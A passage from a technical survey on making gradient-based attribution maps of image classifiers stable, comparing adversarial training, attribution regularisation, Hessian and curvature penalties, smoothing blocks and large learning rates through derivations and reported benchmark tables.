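Mehrpanah and colleagues found that the penalty in one case made plain-gradient maps more sensitive instead of less. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it raised sensitivity from 0.35 to above 0.5 on the 0-to-2 scale used above. For a small vision transformer on the same dataset, it lowered sensitivity from 0.29 to 0.22. They don't explain the difference. The ratio argument shows that the penalty can raise sensitivity, but nobody has shown that it accounts for the rise here.

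### Adversarial training as a gradient penalty

Adversarial training fits the network to the worst nearby version of each image instead of the image itself:

minimise over θ the average of max L(x + δ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Finding the exact maximum is infeasible, so the usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss and clips the result so that no pixel changes by more than ε.

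For a small ε, a first-order expansion gives L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇ₓL·δ. Each pixel contributes most to the product when it moves by the full ε in the direction of its own derivative's sign. The worst perturbation is therefore δ = ε·sign(∇ₓL), and

max L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. For a gradient of (3, −4), the added term is 7ε.

So adversarial training is roughly a gradient-norm penalty that uses the sum of the gradient entries' absolute values instead of the sum of their squares. The squared penalty pulls each entry towards zero in proportion to its size, so it has little effect on small entries. The absolute-value penalty pulls every non-zero entry equally hard, which tends to push small ones all the way to zero. We should therefore expect adversarial training to produce sparser maps, with the scores concentrated on fewer pixels.

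*Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Gong, Dou and Farnia, 2024) uses adversarial training to design gradient penalties. Instead of imposing a hard limit on the perturbation δ, it subtracts a function h(δ) from the attacker's objective. To first order, the added training term is then the maximum of ∇ₓL·δ − h(δ) over δ, so the choice of h determines the penalty. With h(δ) = ‖δ‖²/(4λ), the maximum lies at δ = 2λ∇ₓL and equals λ‖∇ₓL‖², which is the gradient-norm penalty. Other choices of h favour attribution maps in which whole groups of pixels are zero. The paper aimed to produce maps with a readable structure, which is a different property from robustness to attack.

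The first-order expansion leaves out the Hessian, and the Hessian is what makes a gradient unsteady. Yeh and colleagues include it. They consider two classes, a logit f that is twice differentiable in the input, and the logistic loss ℓ. Expanding f with an exact remainder shows that a perturbation within the radius changes f by at most

u(x) = ε‖∇f(x)‖₁ + (ε²/2)·sup‖∇²f(x + δ)‖,

where the supremum runs over all allowed δ and the norm of the Hessian is the one that matches the limit on δ. The logistic loss never changes by more than f does. Hence

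E[max ℓ(f(x + δ), y)] ≤ E[ℓ(f(x), y)] + E[u(x)].

They conclude that minimising the adversarial loss in effect minimises a loss with penalties on the gradient and the Hessian, and so can lead to smooth gradients. The inequality doesn't support this. It guarantees that the adversarial loss is close to the ordinary one when the gradient and the Hessian are small, but the Hessian can be large even when the adversarial loss is small. For example, adding the small, rapid ripple from earlier to f barely changes the clean or the adversarial loss but makes the Hessian very large.

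Whether adversarial training smooths gradients in practice must therefore be tested. In 2019 the same paper compared an ordinary network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with one adversarially trained using PGD. Sensitivity was the largest change in the attribution across 50 random perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel. It fell from 2.32 to 0.21 for gradient times input and from 2.05 to 0.16 for integrated gradients. Part of these drops may come from shorter gradients. The described procedure scales each map to length 1, which would remove this effect, but two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so the value of 2.32 must come from some other scaling.

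The paper's second measure, infidelity, is how poorly an attribution Φ predicts the change in output when the input changes by a substantial amount I. It is the average of (I·Φ(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))². Adversarial training reduced it from 2.42 to 0.36 for gradient times input. This makes sense because a gradient describes a function perfectly if the function has no curvature. But infidelity is in squared units of the output, so a network whose output varies less tends to have lower infidelity even if its maps are no more accurate in relative terms.

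### Robust attribution regularisation

Adversarial training protects the prediction and affects the attribution only as a by-product. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, put the attribution into the objective. One version of their loss is

L(x) + λ·max ‖IG(x → x′)‖₁, with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here IG(x → x′) is the integrated gradients of the loss, with the original image x as baseline and the perturbed image x′ as input. It divides the change in loss among the pixels. If the path from a black image to x′ runs through x, it also equals the change in attribution along the segment from x to x′.

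With λ = 1, robust attribution regularisation differs from adversarial training only in summing the absolute values of the entries of IG(x → x′). By completeness, the entries themselves add up to L(x′) − L(x), so a plain sum would turn the objective into L(x) + max(L(x′) − L(x)), which is adversarial training. The absolute values matter when pixels push the loss in opposite directions. If a perturbation raises the loss by 0.5 through one pixel and lowers it by 0.4 through another, adversarial training penalises only the net increase of 0.1, whereas robust attribution regularisation penalises the total of 0.9.

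For a single unit and λ = 1, the worst perturbation moves every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, so no pixel contributions cancel and the two methods are identical. They also agree to first order for small ε, where both terms reduce to ε‖∇ₓL‖₁. The additional protection must therefore come from how the gradient changes between x and x′.

The objective targets the right quantity but still measures its size, so shrinking every gradient along the path lowers the term without changing the direction of the attribution map. The method also takes more computation than a plain gradient-norm penalty, because it has to approximate an integral of gradients, search for the worst x′ and then differentiate the result with respect to the weights.

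### Sparser maps and output stability

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (March 2026), Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi tested how adversarial training affects saliency maps. On Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, they compared ordinary training, PGD adversarial training, and adversarial training with an added smoothing block. The perturbation radius, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, was 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1/255 for Imagenette. They differentiated the logit of the predicted class and averaged the results over 1,000 test images that all three networks classified correctly.

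They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels have equal scores and approaches 1 when a single pixel has all of the score. Adversarial training raised the index on all three datasets, as expected from the sum of absolute values. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2020) had already reported this effect. The maps also became more stable under Gaussian noise, as measured by structural similarity.

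Relative output stability (ROS) went the other way. It compares the change in the map φ with the change in the logits z:

ROS = max over x′ of ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′))/φ(x)‖ / ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖.

The division in the numerator is pixel by pixel, and x′ ranges over nearby images with the same predicted class. A small constant keeps the denominator away from zero. Lower values are better. The table gives results for plain-gradient maps.

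| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Gini index | ROS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | ordinary | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST | adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| Fashion-MNIST | adversarial, smoothed | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial, smoothed | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 |
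| Imagenette | ordinary | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
| Imagenette | adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| Imagenette | adversarial, smoothed | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training does raise ROS, but this doesn't show that a user would see less stable maps. Bhusal and colleagues read the increase as a hidden drawback, in that explanations can change even when the logits barely move. That reading is doubtful, because the ratio can rise even if the maps have become steadier. ROS divides the relative change in the map by the change in the logits, which adversarial training is designed to reduce. If a network's map changes by 10% while its logits move by 1, the ratio is 0.1. If adversarial training halves the change in the map but cuts the change in the logits to 0.2, the ratio rises to 0.25. Sparsity can also inflate ROS, because dividing by φ(x) magnifies changes at pixels whose score is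 close to zero, and a sparse map has many of those.

The remedy is a smoothing block that acts on the feature maps, the grids of activations that one convolutional layer passes to the next. The block blurs each map with a 3 × 3 Gaussian filter, combines the blurred channels using learned weights, and adds the result back to the original maps. It was designed on the assumption that sharp local fluctuations in the activations cause sharp changes in the gradient. In tests on CIFAR-10, ROS was lowest when the block was placed after the first group of layers.

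The block further improved structural similarity under noise, most clearly on Imagenette. It reversed about two thirds of the increase in ROS on Fashion-MNIST but almost none of it on CIFAR-10. The type of filter also mattered. On Fashion-MNIST, a median filter lowered ROS for the plain gradient to 10.01, below its value under ordinary training, but raised ROS for integrated gradients from 9.19 to 11.94.

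Adversarial training lowered accuracy by about 10 points on the two smaller datasets and by 25.5 on Imagenette, where smoothing lowered it by another 4. Even so, adversarial training on Imagenette raised accuracy under attack only from 1.6% to 12.2% and hardly made the maps sparser.

To test faithfulness, the researchers removed the pixels that each map ranked highest, filled them in from their surroundings, and measured how far performance fell. A larger fall means the network relies more on those pixels. For the plain gradient, smoothed networks did about as well as adversarially trained ones on the small datasets (0.23 against 0.21, and 0.24 against 0.23) and better on Imagenette (0.19 against 0.13). For integrated gradients, smoothed networks did slightly worse on Fashion-MNIST and Imagenette.

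Finally, 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision rated plain-gradient maps of 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which network had produced each map.

| Average rating | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information to understand the decision | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust in the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

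When the students saw the three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed network's map the most comprehensible, 27% chose the adversarially trained network's and 15% the ordinary one's. They clearly preferred cleaner maps, but none of them saw a map change under a perturbation, so the study didn't test whether they noticed or valued stability. The trust ratings are also a little worrying, because a map can evidently raise trust in a less accurate network. The students trusted the ordinary networks' classifications least, although those networks are about 10 points more accurate than the others on both datasets.

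### Why a large learning rate might smooth the gradient

All of these methods change the training objective or the network. The main claim of Mehrpanah and colleagues' May 2026 paper is that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can produce steadier attributions without either change if its learning rate η, which scales each weight update, is large enough.

The argument starts with curvature in the weights. Take a single weight θ and the loss ½hθ², whose curvature is h. An update changes θ to θ − ηhθ = (1 − ηh)θ, which shrinks towards the minimum only if h is below 2/η. Training with a large learning rate cannot settle in a sharply curved minimum, because it would bounce out. For many weights, Wu and Su (2023) proved a related limit in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. With a quadratic loss, SGD can be stable at a minimum only if

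tr(G_θ) ≤ 2/η,

where G_θ is the part of the weight Hessian that comes from first derivatives of the outputs. A learning rate of 0.005 allows a trace of up to 400, while 0.5 allows only 4. Researchers call the region just short of divergence the edge of stability.

Attributions depend on curvature in the pixels, so the argument needs a link between the two. The first layer provides one. Let u = Wx be the inputs to its units, and let a be the derivative of a logit z with respect to u. Then ∂z/∂W = axᵀ, with norm ‖a‖‖x‖, and ∂z/∂x = Wᵀa, with norm at most ‖W‖‖a‖. It follows that

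‖∂z/∂x‖ ≤ (‖W‖/‖x‖)·‖∂z/∂W‖.

If the output reacts weakly to the first layer's weights, it must also react weakly to the pixels, unless W is large compared with the image. The full result has a similar term for every layer and collects them in a factor

c(x) = Σ_l ‖h_{l−1}‖² / (‖θ_l‖²‖∇ₓh_{l−1}‖²),

where h_{l−1} is the input to layer l and θ_l its weights. Combining the two steps limits the largest eigenvalue of the corresponding part of the input Hessian to about 2/(ηc). A higher learning rate lowers this limit.

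The proposition assumes that training has nearly converged to a stable minimum, that the loss is twice differentiable in the weights and pixels, and that c does not fall as the learning rate η rises. The derivation also uses squared loss instead of cross-entropy, neglects the second derivatives of the logits, and excludes adaptive optimisers. A ReLU network violates the differentiability assumption at every kink, so the theory covers softmax curvature but not the jumps in the gradient at the kinks. In a small network trained on MNIST, c rose with the learning rate, and sensitivity fell well before training had converged.

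Even with all the assumptions, the proof doesn't quite establish that a larger learning rate η lowers curvature. It shows that an upper bound on curvature falls as η grows, but the network trained with the smaller learning rate may already have had curvature far below its own bound. The paper responds by arguing that the gap between curvature and bound narrows as η grows. That works against the claim, because if the gap narrows, curvature could stay the same or even rise while the bound falls. The proposition describes a plausible mechanism, and the support for it comes from the experiments.

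### Accuracy and sensitivity on Imagenette

In symbols, the sensitivity score used earlier to compare activation functions is

R = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖e(x)/‖e(x)‖ − e(x′)/‖e(x′)‖‖ − γ‖l − l′‖,

where x′ = x + δ, e is the attribution, l and l′ are the log-probabilities before and after the change, and γ = 0.0001. The first part equals 2 sin(α/2) for an angle α between the maps, so it ignores their length. That makes R a much better test of these methods than a measure that rewards short gradients.

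Mehrpanah and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, from scratch, both with ReLU. Their "explicit curvature regularization" is the gradient-norm penalty, applied to the log-probability of the correct class with λ = 0.1, and contains no Hessian. They also included sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains against the worst small change to the weights. The table gives means and spreads.

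| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT accuracy | ViT sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 77 ± 3% | 0.61 ± 0.5 | 67 ± 1% | 0.11 ± 0.1 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 84 ± 3% | 0.11 ± 0.3 | 74 ± 2% | 0.08 ± 0.1 |
| Adversarial training | 78 ± 2% | 0.21 ± 0.3 | 68 ± 1% | 0.08 ± 0.0 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79 ± 4% | 0.30 ± 0.5 | 66 ± 2% | 0.10 ± 0.1 |
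| Large learning rate | 83 ± 2% | 0.10 ± 0.2 | 73 ± 1% | 0.07 ± 0.0 |

On the ResNet-50, raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 reduced sensitivity about as much as the gradient-norm penalty, without a second backward pass. Sensitivity got worse again at excessively large rates. With a single large rate, the transformer's training became unstable in the final classification layer, so it needed a rate of 0.01 for that layer and 0.1 for the rest of the network. Its attribution maps were fairly steady even before the rate was raised.

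Theспread of the sensitivity R is often larger than its mean. With 500 images per setting, the means still differ reliably. But R can't fall below zero, so a mean of 0.11 with a spread of 0.3 implies that most maps hardly change while a minority change a lot. A low mean therefore doesn't guarantee a stable map for any particular image.

The baseline is also weak. It reached 77% on Imagenette, while Bhusal and colleagues reached 96.3% with a smaller ResNet-18, also trained from scratch. Stopping every run at the same training loss may partly explain the low accuracy, but 0.005 is a cautious learning rate for a ResNet, and some of the gain may come from raising it. The comparison with adversarial training is even less informative. The perturbation radius on the ResNet-50 was 0.0001, at most a few hundredths of one brightness level, which explains why adversarial training didn't reduce accuracy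 and may explain why it helped less.

The attack may also have been too weak, since it took only ten steps of size 0.01 inside a radius of 1. In a separate test with random perturbations, the average score was 0.15 for both the gradient-norm penalty and the large learning rate, higher than the 0.11 and 0.10 under attack. The worst perturbation in a set must score at least as high as the average one. Unless the random perturbations were larger, the attack did not find the worst case, and the true sensitivities are higher than those in the table.

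The ranking of the training methods also depends on the attribution method. For integrated gradients on the ResNet-50, sensitivity was only 0.10 without regularisation. Adversarial training lowered it to 0.04 and the large learning rate to 0.05, but the gradient-norm penalty lowered it only to 0.08. All the networks were trained from scratch on small datasets, so these results don't show whether fine-tuning a large pretrained model with a high learning rate would have the same effect.

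### Why softmax attention maps often don't benefit

Users of vision transformers often look at attention weights instead of gradients. In each attention layer, the network compares every image patch with every other, and softmax turns each patch's comparison scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Users display these weights over the image as an attribution.

The distance an attack can move an attention map depends on the map's entropy, −Σⱼ aⱼ log aⱼ, where aⱼ is the weight on patch j. Entropy is zero when one patch has all the weight and highest when all patches share it equally. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that raising the lowest entropy a layer can reach reduces the largest possible change in its attention map. With two patches and no restriction, the weights can move from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41. If each patch must keep a weight of at least 0.4, the largest move is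 from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.6), a distance of 0.28.

A large learning rate increases the magnitude of the matrices that produce attention's comparison scores. Larger scores concentrate the softmax weights, which lowers the entropy they can reach and lets an attack change them more. On Imagenette, the sensitivity of attention averaged over all layers rose from 0.03 to 0.11 with the large learning rate and to 0.12 with the gradient-norm penalty. The sensitivity of attention rollout, which propagates the weights from layer to layer, rose from 0.12 to 0.35 with the large learning rate and to 0.30 with the penalty. Adversarial training slightly lowered both sensitivities.

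The unregularised network's attention maps were steady but not very informative. Their average entropy was 5.26 out of a possible 5.27, so they barely distinguished one patch from another. The learning rate's effect also varied between datasets. On CIFAR-10, changing it cut the sensitivity of the last layer's map from 0.91 to 0.00 but raised that of rollout from 0.70 to 0.77.

To check that normalisation was the cause, the researchers replaced softmax with an attention function whose weights don't have to sum to 1. On Imagenette, the large learning rate then lowered the sensitivity of the last layer's map from 0.47 to 0.33 and of rollout from 0.29 to 0.17. This worked only when the new function used GELU, and the paper doesn't establish why. The sensitivity of maps that combine attention with gradients still rose, from 0.73 to 1.01.

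## Penalising the input Hessian

Penalising the input Hessian limits changes in the input gradient more directly than shrinking the gradient does, because a small gradient can still change direction. The Hessian measures how fast the gradient changes as the input changes. In 2020, Dombrowski and colleagues proposed adding the Hessian's size to the training loss, based on a bound on how far an attacker can change the gradient by moving the input.

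### The path bound

Suppose the input moves from x to x′ along a path γ(t), with t running from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the gradient changes along the way at the rate H(γ(t))γ′(t). Adding up these changes gives

∇g(x′) − ∇g(x) = ∫₀¹ H(γ(t)) γ′(t) dt.

The length of an integral is at most the integral of the lengths, and ‖Hγ′‖ is at most ‖H‖‖γ′‖. If the Hessian norm never exceeds H* on the path, then

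‖∇g(x′) − ∇g(x)‖ ≤ H* · ∫₀¹ ‖γ′(t)‖ dt = H*·ℓ,

where ℓ is the length of the path.

Dombrowski and colleagues suggest that the path could follow the successive steps of an attack, but any path between the two endpoints can be used, because the left-hand side depends only on those endpoints. The straight line gives the smallest ℓ. They also use the Frobenius norm, although the derivation works with the spectral norm, which is never larger.

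Even the straight line from an image to its attacked version can be long. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. A viewer would hardly notice an attack that changes each of them by 8 brightness levels, but it moves the image a Euclidean distance of 8√3072 ≈ 443 levels, more than the 255 levels between black and white in a single value.

A similar bound holds for integrated gradients. If the input moves by δ, the point a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the input moves by only αδ. The average gradient therefore changes by at most ½H*‖δ‖, half the bound for the gradient at the input. This may partly explain why integrated gradients are steadier under noise. But H* must now bound the curvature all the way back to the baseline, through images that look nothing like the training data.

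### Curvature between the training points

The bound requires a small Hessian along the whole path, but a penalty computed during training measures the Hessian only at the training points. For example, a Softplus unit with β = 100 has a second derivative of about 0.0045 at z = 0.1. For a step of length 0.2, this gives an estimated change in slope of 0.0009. But the step from 0.1 to −0.1 crosses the bend, where the slope falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so the estimate is too small by a factor of about 1,100.

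Training can lower the penalty on such a unit by flattening the bend, as intended, or by shifting it slightly away from the training images, where an attacker can still reach it. Because the penalty falls in both cases, we can't tell from its value after training which one happened. A low value on the training images also doesn't guarantee a low value on other images.

*Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) proves that a classifier's predictions are also robust around an input if curvature is low throughout a ball around it. This result concerns the curvature of the margin, the difference between two class scores, so the scores themselves can curve sharply as long as they curve together. Curvature that all the logits share still matters when a user explains a single logit, because it changes the attribution map.

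### Estimating the norm of a matrix without computing it

The penalised loss is

L + ζ Σ‖H(x)‖²_F,

where the sum runs over the training images, H is the Hessian of the predicted class's score, and ζ is the penalty strength. Computing H exactly takes one backward pass for each input feature. That means 3,072 passes for a CIFAR-10 image and 150,528 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph, at every training step. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) therefore used the exact norm only on three tabular datasets, which have few features.

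Dombrowski and colleagues estimate the norm with a random vector v whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Written out,

‖Hv‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ HᵢⱼHᵢₖvⱼvₖ.

The average of vⱼvₖ is 1 when j = k and 0 otherwise, so on average only the squares Hᵢⱼ² remain:

E‖Hv‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ² = ‖H‖²_F.

The program never has to build H in order to compute Hv:

1. A forward and a backward pass give the gradient ∇g(x), and the software records both passes.
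2. The program draws v and computes the product v·∇g(x), which is a single number.
3. A further backward pass differentiates that number with respect to the input. Since v is constant, the result is Hv.
4. The program squares the entries of Hv, adds them up and averages the result over the images in the batch.
5. It adds the average, multiplied by ζ, to the training loss and differentiates the total with respect to the weights.

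The function g(x) = x₁² + x₁x₂ is small enough to do by hand. Its gradient is (2x₁ + x₂, x₁) and its Hessian is

H = [[2, 1], [1, 0]].

For v = (1, 1), the product in step 2 is 3x₁ + x₂. Its derivatives are (3, 1), and their squares add up to 10. For v = (1, −1), the product is x₁ + x₂, its derivatives are (1, 1), and their squares add up to 2. The mean of 10 and 2 is 6, which equals the exact value, 2² + 1² + 1² + 0² = 6. The other two sign vectors, (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), give the same two results. An estimate from one random sign vector is therefore correct on average, but each single estimate differs from the exact value by 4.

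Dombrowski and colleagues draw v from a normal distribution instead. For this H the mean is still 6, but the standard deviation rises from 4 to about 8.2. A single draw is less noisy when more eigenvalues of H are large. If r of them are equal and the rest are zero, the standard deviation with normal draws is √(2/r) times the true value, or 141% for one eigenvalue and 14% for a hundred. In the 2020 experiments, a single draw per image missed the true Hessian norm by only about 6%, which suggests that the curvature of those logits was spread over many directions. One draw per image was therefore enough, especially since errors partly cancel over a batch.

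The squared Frobenius norm ‖H‖²_F is the sum of the squares of all the eigenvalues of H, but an attacker cares mostly about the largest. Suppose H has one eigenvalue of 5 and a hundred of 1, so that the penalty is 125. Training could reduce the hundred small eigenvalues to zero, cutting the penalty to 25, and leave the largest unchanged. Squaring makes this less likely, because the penalty's gradient with respect to each eigenvalue is proportional to that eigenvalue, but it doesn't rule it out.

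### The combined network under random noise

The main result of the 2020 paper comes from a CIFAR-10 network trained with weight decay of 5e-4, Softplus activations with β = 10, and a Hessian penalty with ζ = 1e-6. The comparison network has ReLU activations, no weight decay and no penalty. The table gives the average Pearson correlations from the Gaussian noise test described earlier, at the same noise level of 2.5%.

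| Attribution method | Original network | Combined network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The last two methods modify the backward pass, so the path bound doesn't cover them, but their maps became steadier as well.

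The two networks differ in all three measures, so these gains reflect the measures' combined effect. Other networks in the same paper help to separate each measure's contribution. The correlations below are for the plain gradient.

| Weight decay | Activation | ζ | Accuracy | Correlation | Hessian norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ReLU | 0 | 85.75% | 0.32 | – |
| 0 | Softplus, β = 10 | 0 | 85.61% | 0.34 | 503.6 |
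| 0 | Softplus, β = 10 | 1e-6 | 85.74% | 0.73 | 21.5 |
| 5e-4 | Softplus, β = 10 | 0 | 88.84% | 0.49 | 91.7 |
| 5e-4 | Softplus, β = 10 | 1e-6 | 88.24% | 0.73 | 17.7 |

With the penalty, weight decay did not visibly change the correlation, but it raised accuracy by 2.5 points. Most of the gain in stability came from the penalty. The penalty needed Softplus, because the logits of a ReLU network have no Hessian to penalise, but Softplus with β = 10 barely improved stability by itself. The penalty also did more than shrink the weights. Without weight decay, it reduced the Hessian norm by a factor of 23, while the average weight norm fell only from 30.0 to 22.5.

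The result also shows that low curvature at the training images extended to other images and some distance around them. The penalty was never applied to the test images, and the noise moved each of them about 350 brightness levels away, not much less than the 8-level attack described above. The effect weakened with distance. For the network with the penalty but no weight decay, the correlation fell from 0.97 at a noise level of 0.5% to 0.92 at 1% and 0.73 at 2.5%. The penalty also helped less when the noise turned a few pixels fully black or white, which changes those pixels much more.

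But Gaussian noise is the test on which this penalty should do best. To first order, noise δ with standard deviation σ changes the gradient by Hδ, and the average of ‖Hδ‖² is σ²‖H‖²_F, which is the penalty multiplied by σ². The correlation ignores the gradient's length, so the test doesn't match the objective exactly, but both average over the same random directions. An attacker searches for the worst direction, and the paper didn't test the penalised networks against attacks.

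### Replacing the second derivative with a difference

An older curvature penalty uses gradients at two separate points. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues introduced it in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018, published at CVPR 2019) to make predictions robust, rather than explanations. They had noticed that adversarial training greatly lowers the curvature of the loss with respect to the input, and asked whether lowering it directly would have the same benefit.

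A one-dimensional example shows why it might. Suppose the loss has slope 1 at an image and must rise by 1 before the prediction changes. If the loss is linear, the attacker needs a step of length 1. If its second derivative is 4, a step of length ½ is enough, because ½ + ½·4·(½)² = 1.

They start from the same identity as the 2020 paper, E‖Hz‖² = ‖H‖²_F, but approximate the product by a finite difference:

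Hz ≈ (∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x))/h,

where ℓ is the loss, z a direction and h the step size. They then drop the average over random directions. In their measurements only a few eigenvalues were large, so most random directions would reveal little. The gradient, by contrast, tends to point where the curvature is high. The average cosine between it and the top eigenvector was 0.43 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, against about 0.02 for two random vectors. They therefore set z to the sign of the gradient, scaled to length 1, and penalise

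‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖².

They keep h finite to measure how the gradient changes over the neighbourhood an attacker explores. In most experiments h rose to 1.5. On the 0-to-255 pixel scale stated in the paper, this would move each colour value by less than 0.03 levels, far below the attack radius of 8. On a 0-to-1 scale it would be about 7 levels, which is close to that radius, so that reading fits the stated purpose much better.

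A finite step also has an advantage for attributions because it can straddle a kink. In the two-unit ReLU network from earlier, the gradients at (0, −t) and (0, t) are the weight vectors w₂ and w₁. The squared length of their difference is 2, however small t is, while the Hessian is zero at both points. Training can reduce this difference by making w₁ and w₂ more alike.

A poor choice of direction can lose this advantage. At (0, −t) the gradient is w₂ = (1, −1)/√2, and its normalised sign vector is the same. A step in that direction leaves w₁·x unchanged, so the first unit stays off however large h is, and the penalty on this network's output is exactly zero. The attack that turns the gradient by 90 degrees moves straight up. Penalising curvature along the gradient suits attacks on the prediction, because they follow the gradient. Attacks on the attribution move mostly across it, so random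 directions look safer for them, at least in principle.

In practice, the single direction was a better proxy than this example suggests. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also estimated the full Frobenius norm, using 100 random directions per image, and the norm fell during training along with the penalised quantity.

They fine-tuned two pre-trained CIFAR-10 networks with the penalty for 20 epochs. They then attacked the predictions with 20 steps of projected gradient descent, which could change each colour value by up to 8 levels. The figures for adversarial training come from earlier work.

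| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, attacked | WideResNet, clean | WideResNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| Curvature penalty | 81.2% | 36.3% | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Some defences appear to work only because they make gradients useless to the attacker. To check for this, the researchers ran the attack on the WideResNet for 100 steps, which left accuracy at 41.1%, and tried an attack that uses no gradients, which left it at 44.5%. The robustness was therefore probably real, but the defence lowered clean accuracy by more than 10 points on both networks. The researchers tested only the robustness of predictions and did not examine attributions.

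Later work on attributions used the method as a baseline. *Robust Ranking Explanations* (2023) compares its own training method with an "estimated Hessian" penalty, which it credits to Dombrowski and colleagues. But its formula is the finite difference along the sign of the gradient, whereas Dombrowski and colleagues differentiated exactly and used random directions. Results for that baseline are therefore evidence about the sign-direction penalty, and the random-direction penalty might do better or worse.

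### Smooth surface regularisation

To make attributions robust in ReLU networks, Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, penalise the largest eigenvalue alone. Their reason is the first-order bound given earlier, in which the largest-magnitude eigenvalue limits how far a small step can change the gradient. Smooth surface regularisation (SSR) minimises

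L + λ·s·ξ_max,

where ξ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss and s is a scaling constant. They use λ = 0.3 and s = 10⁶. The constant is so large because they measure pixels in brightness levels. Second derivatives per level are 255² = 65,025 times smaller than on a 0-to-1 scale, where s = 1 worked well.

The Hessian here is the softmax curvature derived earlier, H = Jᵀ(diag p − ppᵀ)J, where J holds the derivatives of the logits and p the class probabilities. H has one row per colour value in the image, but its non-zero eigenvalues can be computed from a much smaller matrix. Factoring diag p − ppᵀ as MMᵀ and setting B = JᵀM gives H = BBᵀ, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues as BᵀB. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, H is 3,072 × 3,072 and BᵀB is only 10 × 10.

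The formula treats J as constant, so it leaves out the kinks. What remains is closely related to the gradient-norm penalty. With two classes, let a and b be the gradients of the two logits and p the probability of the correct class. Then

H = p(1 − p)(a − b)(a − b)ᵀ,

and its largest eigenvalue is p(1 − p)‖a − b‖². The squared length of the loss gradient is (1 − p)²‖a − b‖². Both penalties shrink the same vector, a − b, and SSR weighs it p/(1 − p) times as heavily. This factor is 1 for an undecided network and 9 when p = 0.9. SSR thus keeps acting on fairly confident images for longer, which is a real difference, but it has no term for how fast a or b changes.

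With C classes, H has at most C − 1 non-zero eigenvalues, which sum to the squared gradient length averaged over the classes. The largest eigenvalue therefore lies between 1/(C − 1) of that average and the full average. Penalising H can improve an attribution of the logit only indirectly, by making the logit gradients smaller or better behaved.

Wang and colleagues tested SSR against attribution attacks, comparing it with PGD adversarial training and with the robust attribution regularisation of Chen and colleagues. They trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked 500 images per network for 50 steps, changing each colour value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. They used the top-k attack with k = 20 and the 2019 target-map attack, which they call "manipulate".

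They report each measure as the area under its curve over log₂ of the attack size. Since log₂ runs from 1 to 4, the table below divides each area by 3 to give an average over attack sizes. The maps are gradient times input. Higher overlap and rank correlation are better, as is lower cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity).

| Attack | Training | Top-20 overlap | Rank correlation | Cosine distance |
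|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | ordinary | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| Top-k | SSR | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| Top-k | adversarial | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Top-k | robust attribution | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| Manipulate | ordinary | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Manipulate | SSR | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Manipulate | adversarial | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Manipulate | robust attribution | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

SSR improved all three measures under both attacks. It did the same for integrated gradients, where the top-k attack left an average overlap of 0.35 instead of 0.28 and a rank correlation of 0.79 instead of 0.65. So penalising softmax curvature makes attacks harder, even in a network with many kinks. But the improvement was small for the highest-ranked features, which people look at first. The top-k attack left an average of between four and five of the top 20 in place, compared with between three and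 four after ordinary training.

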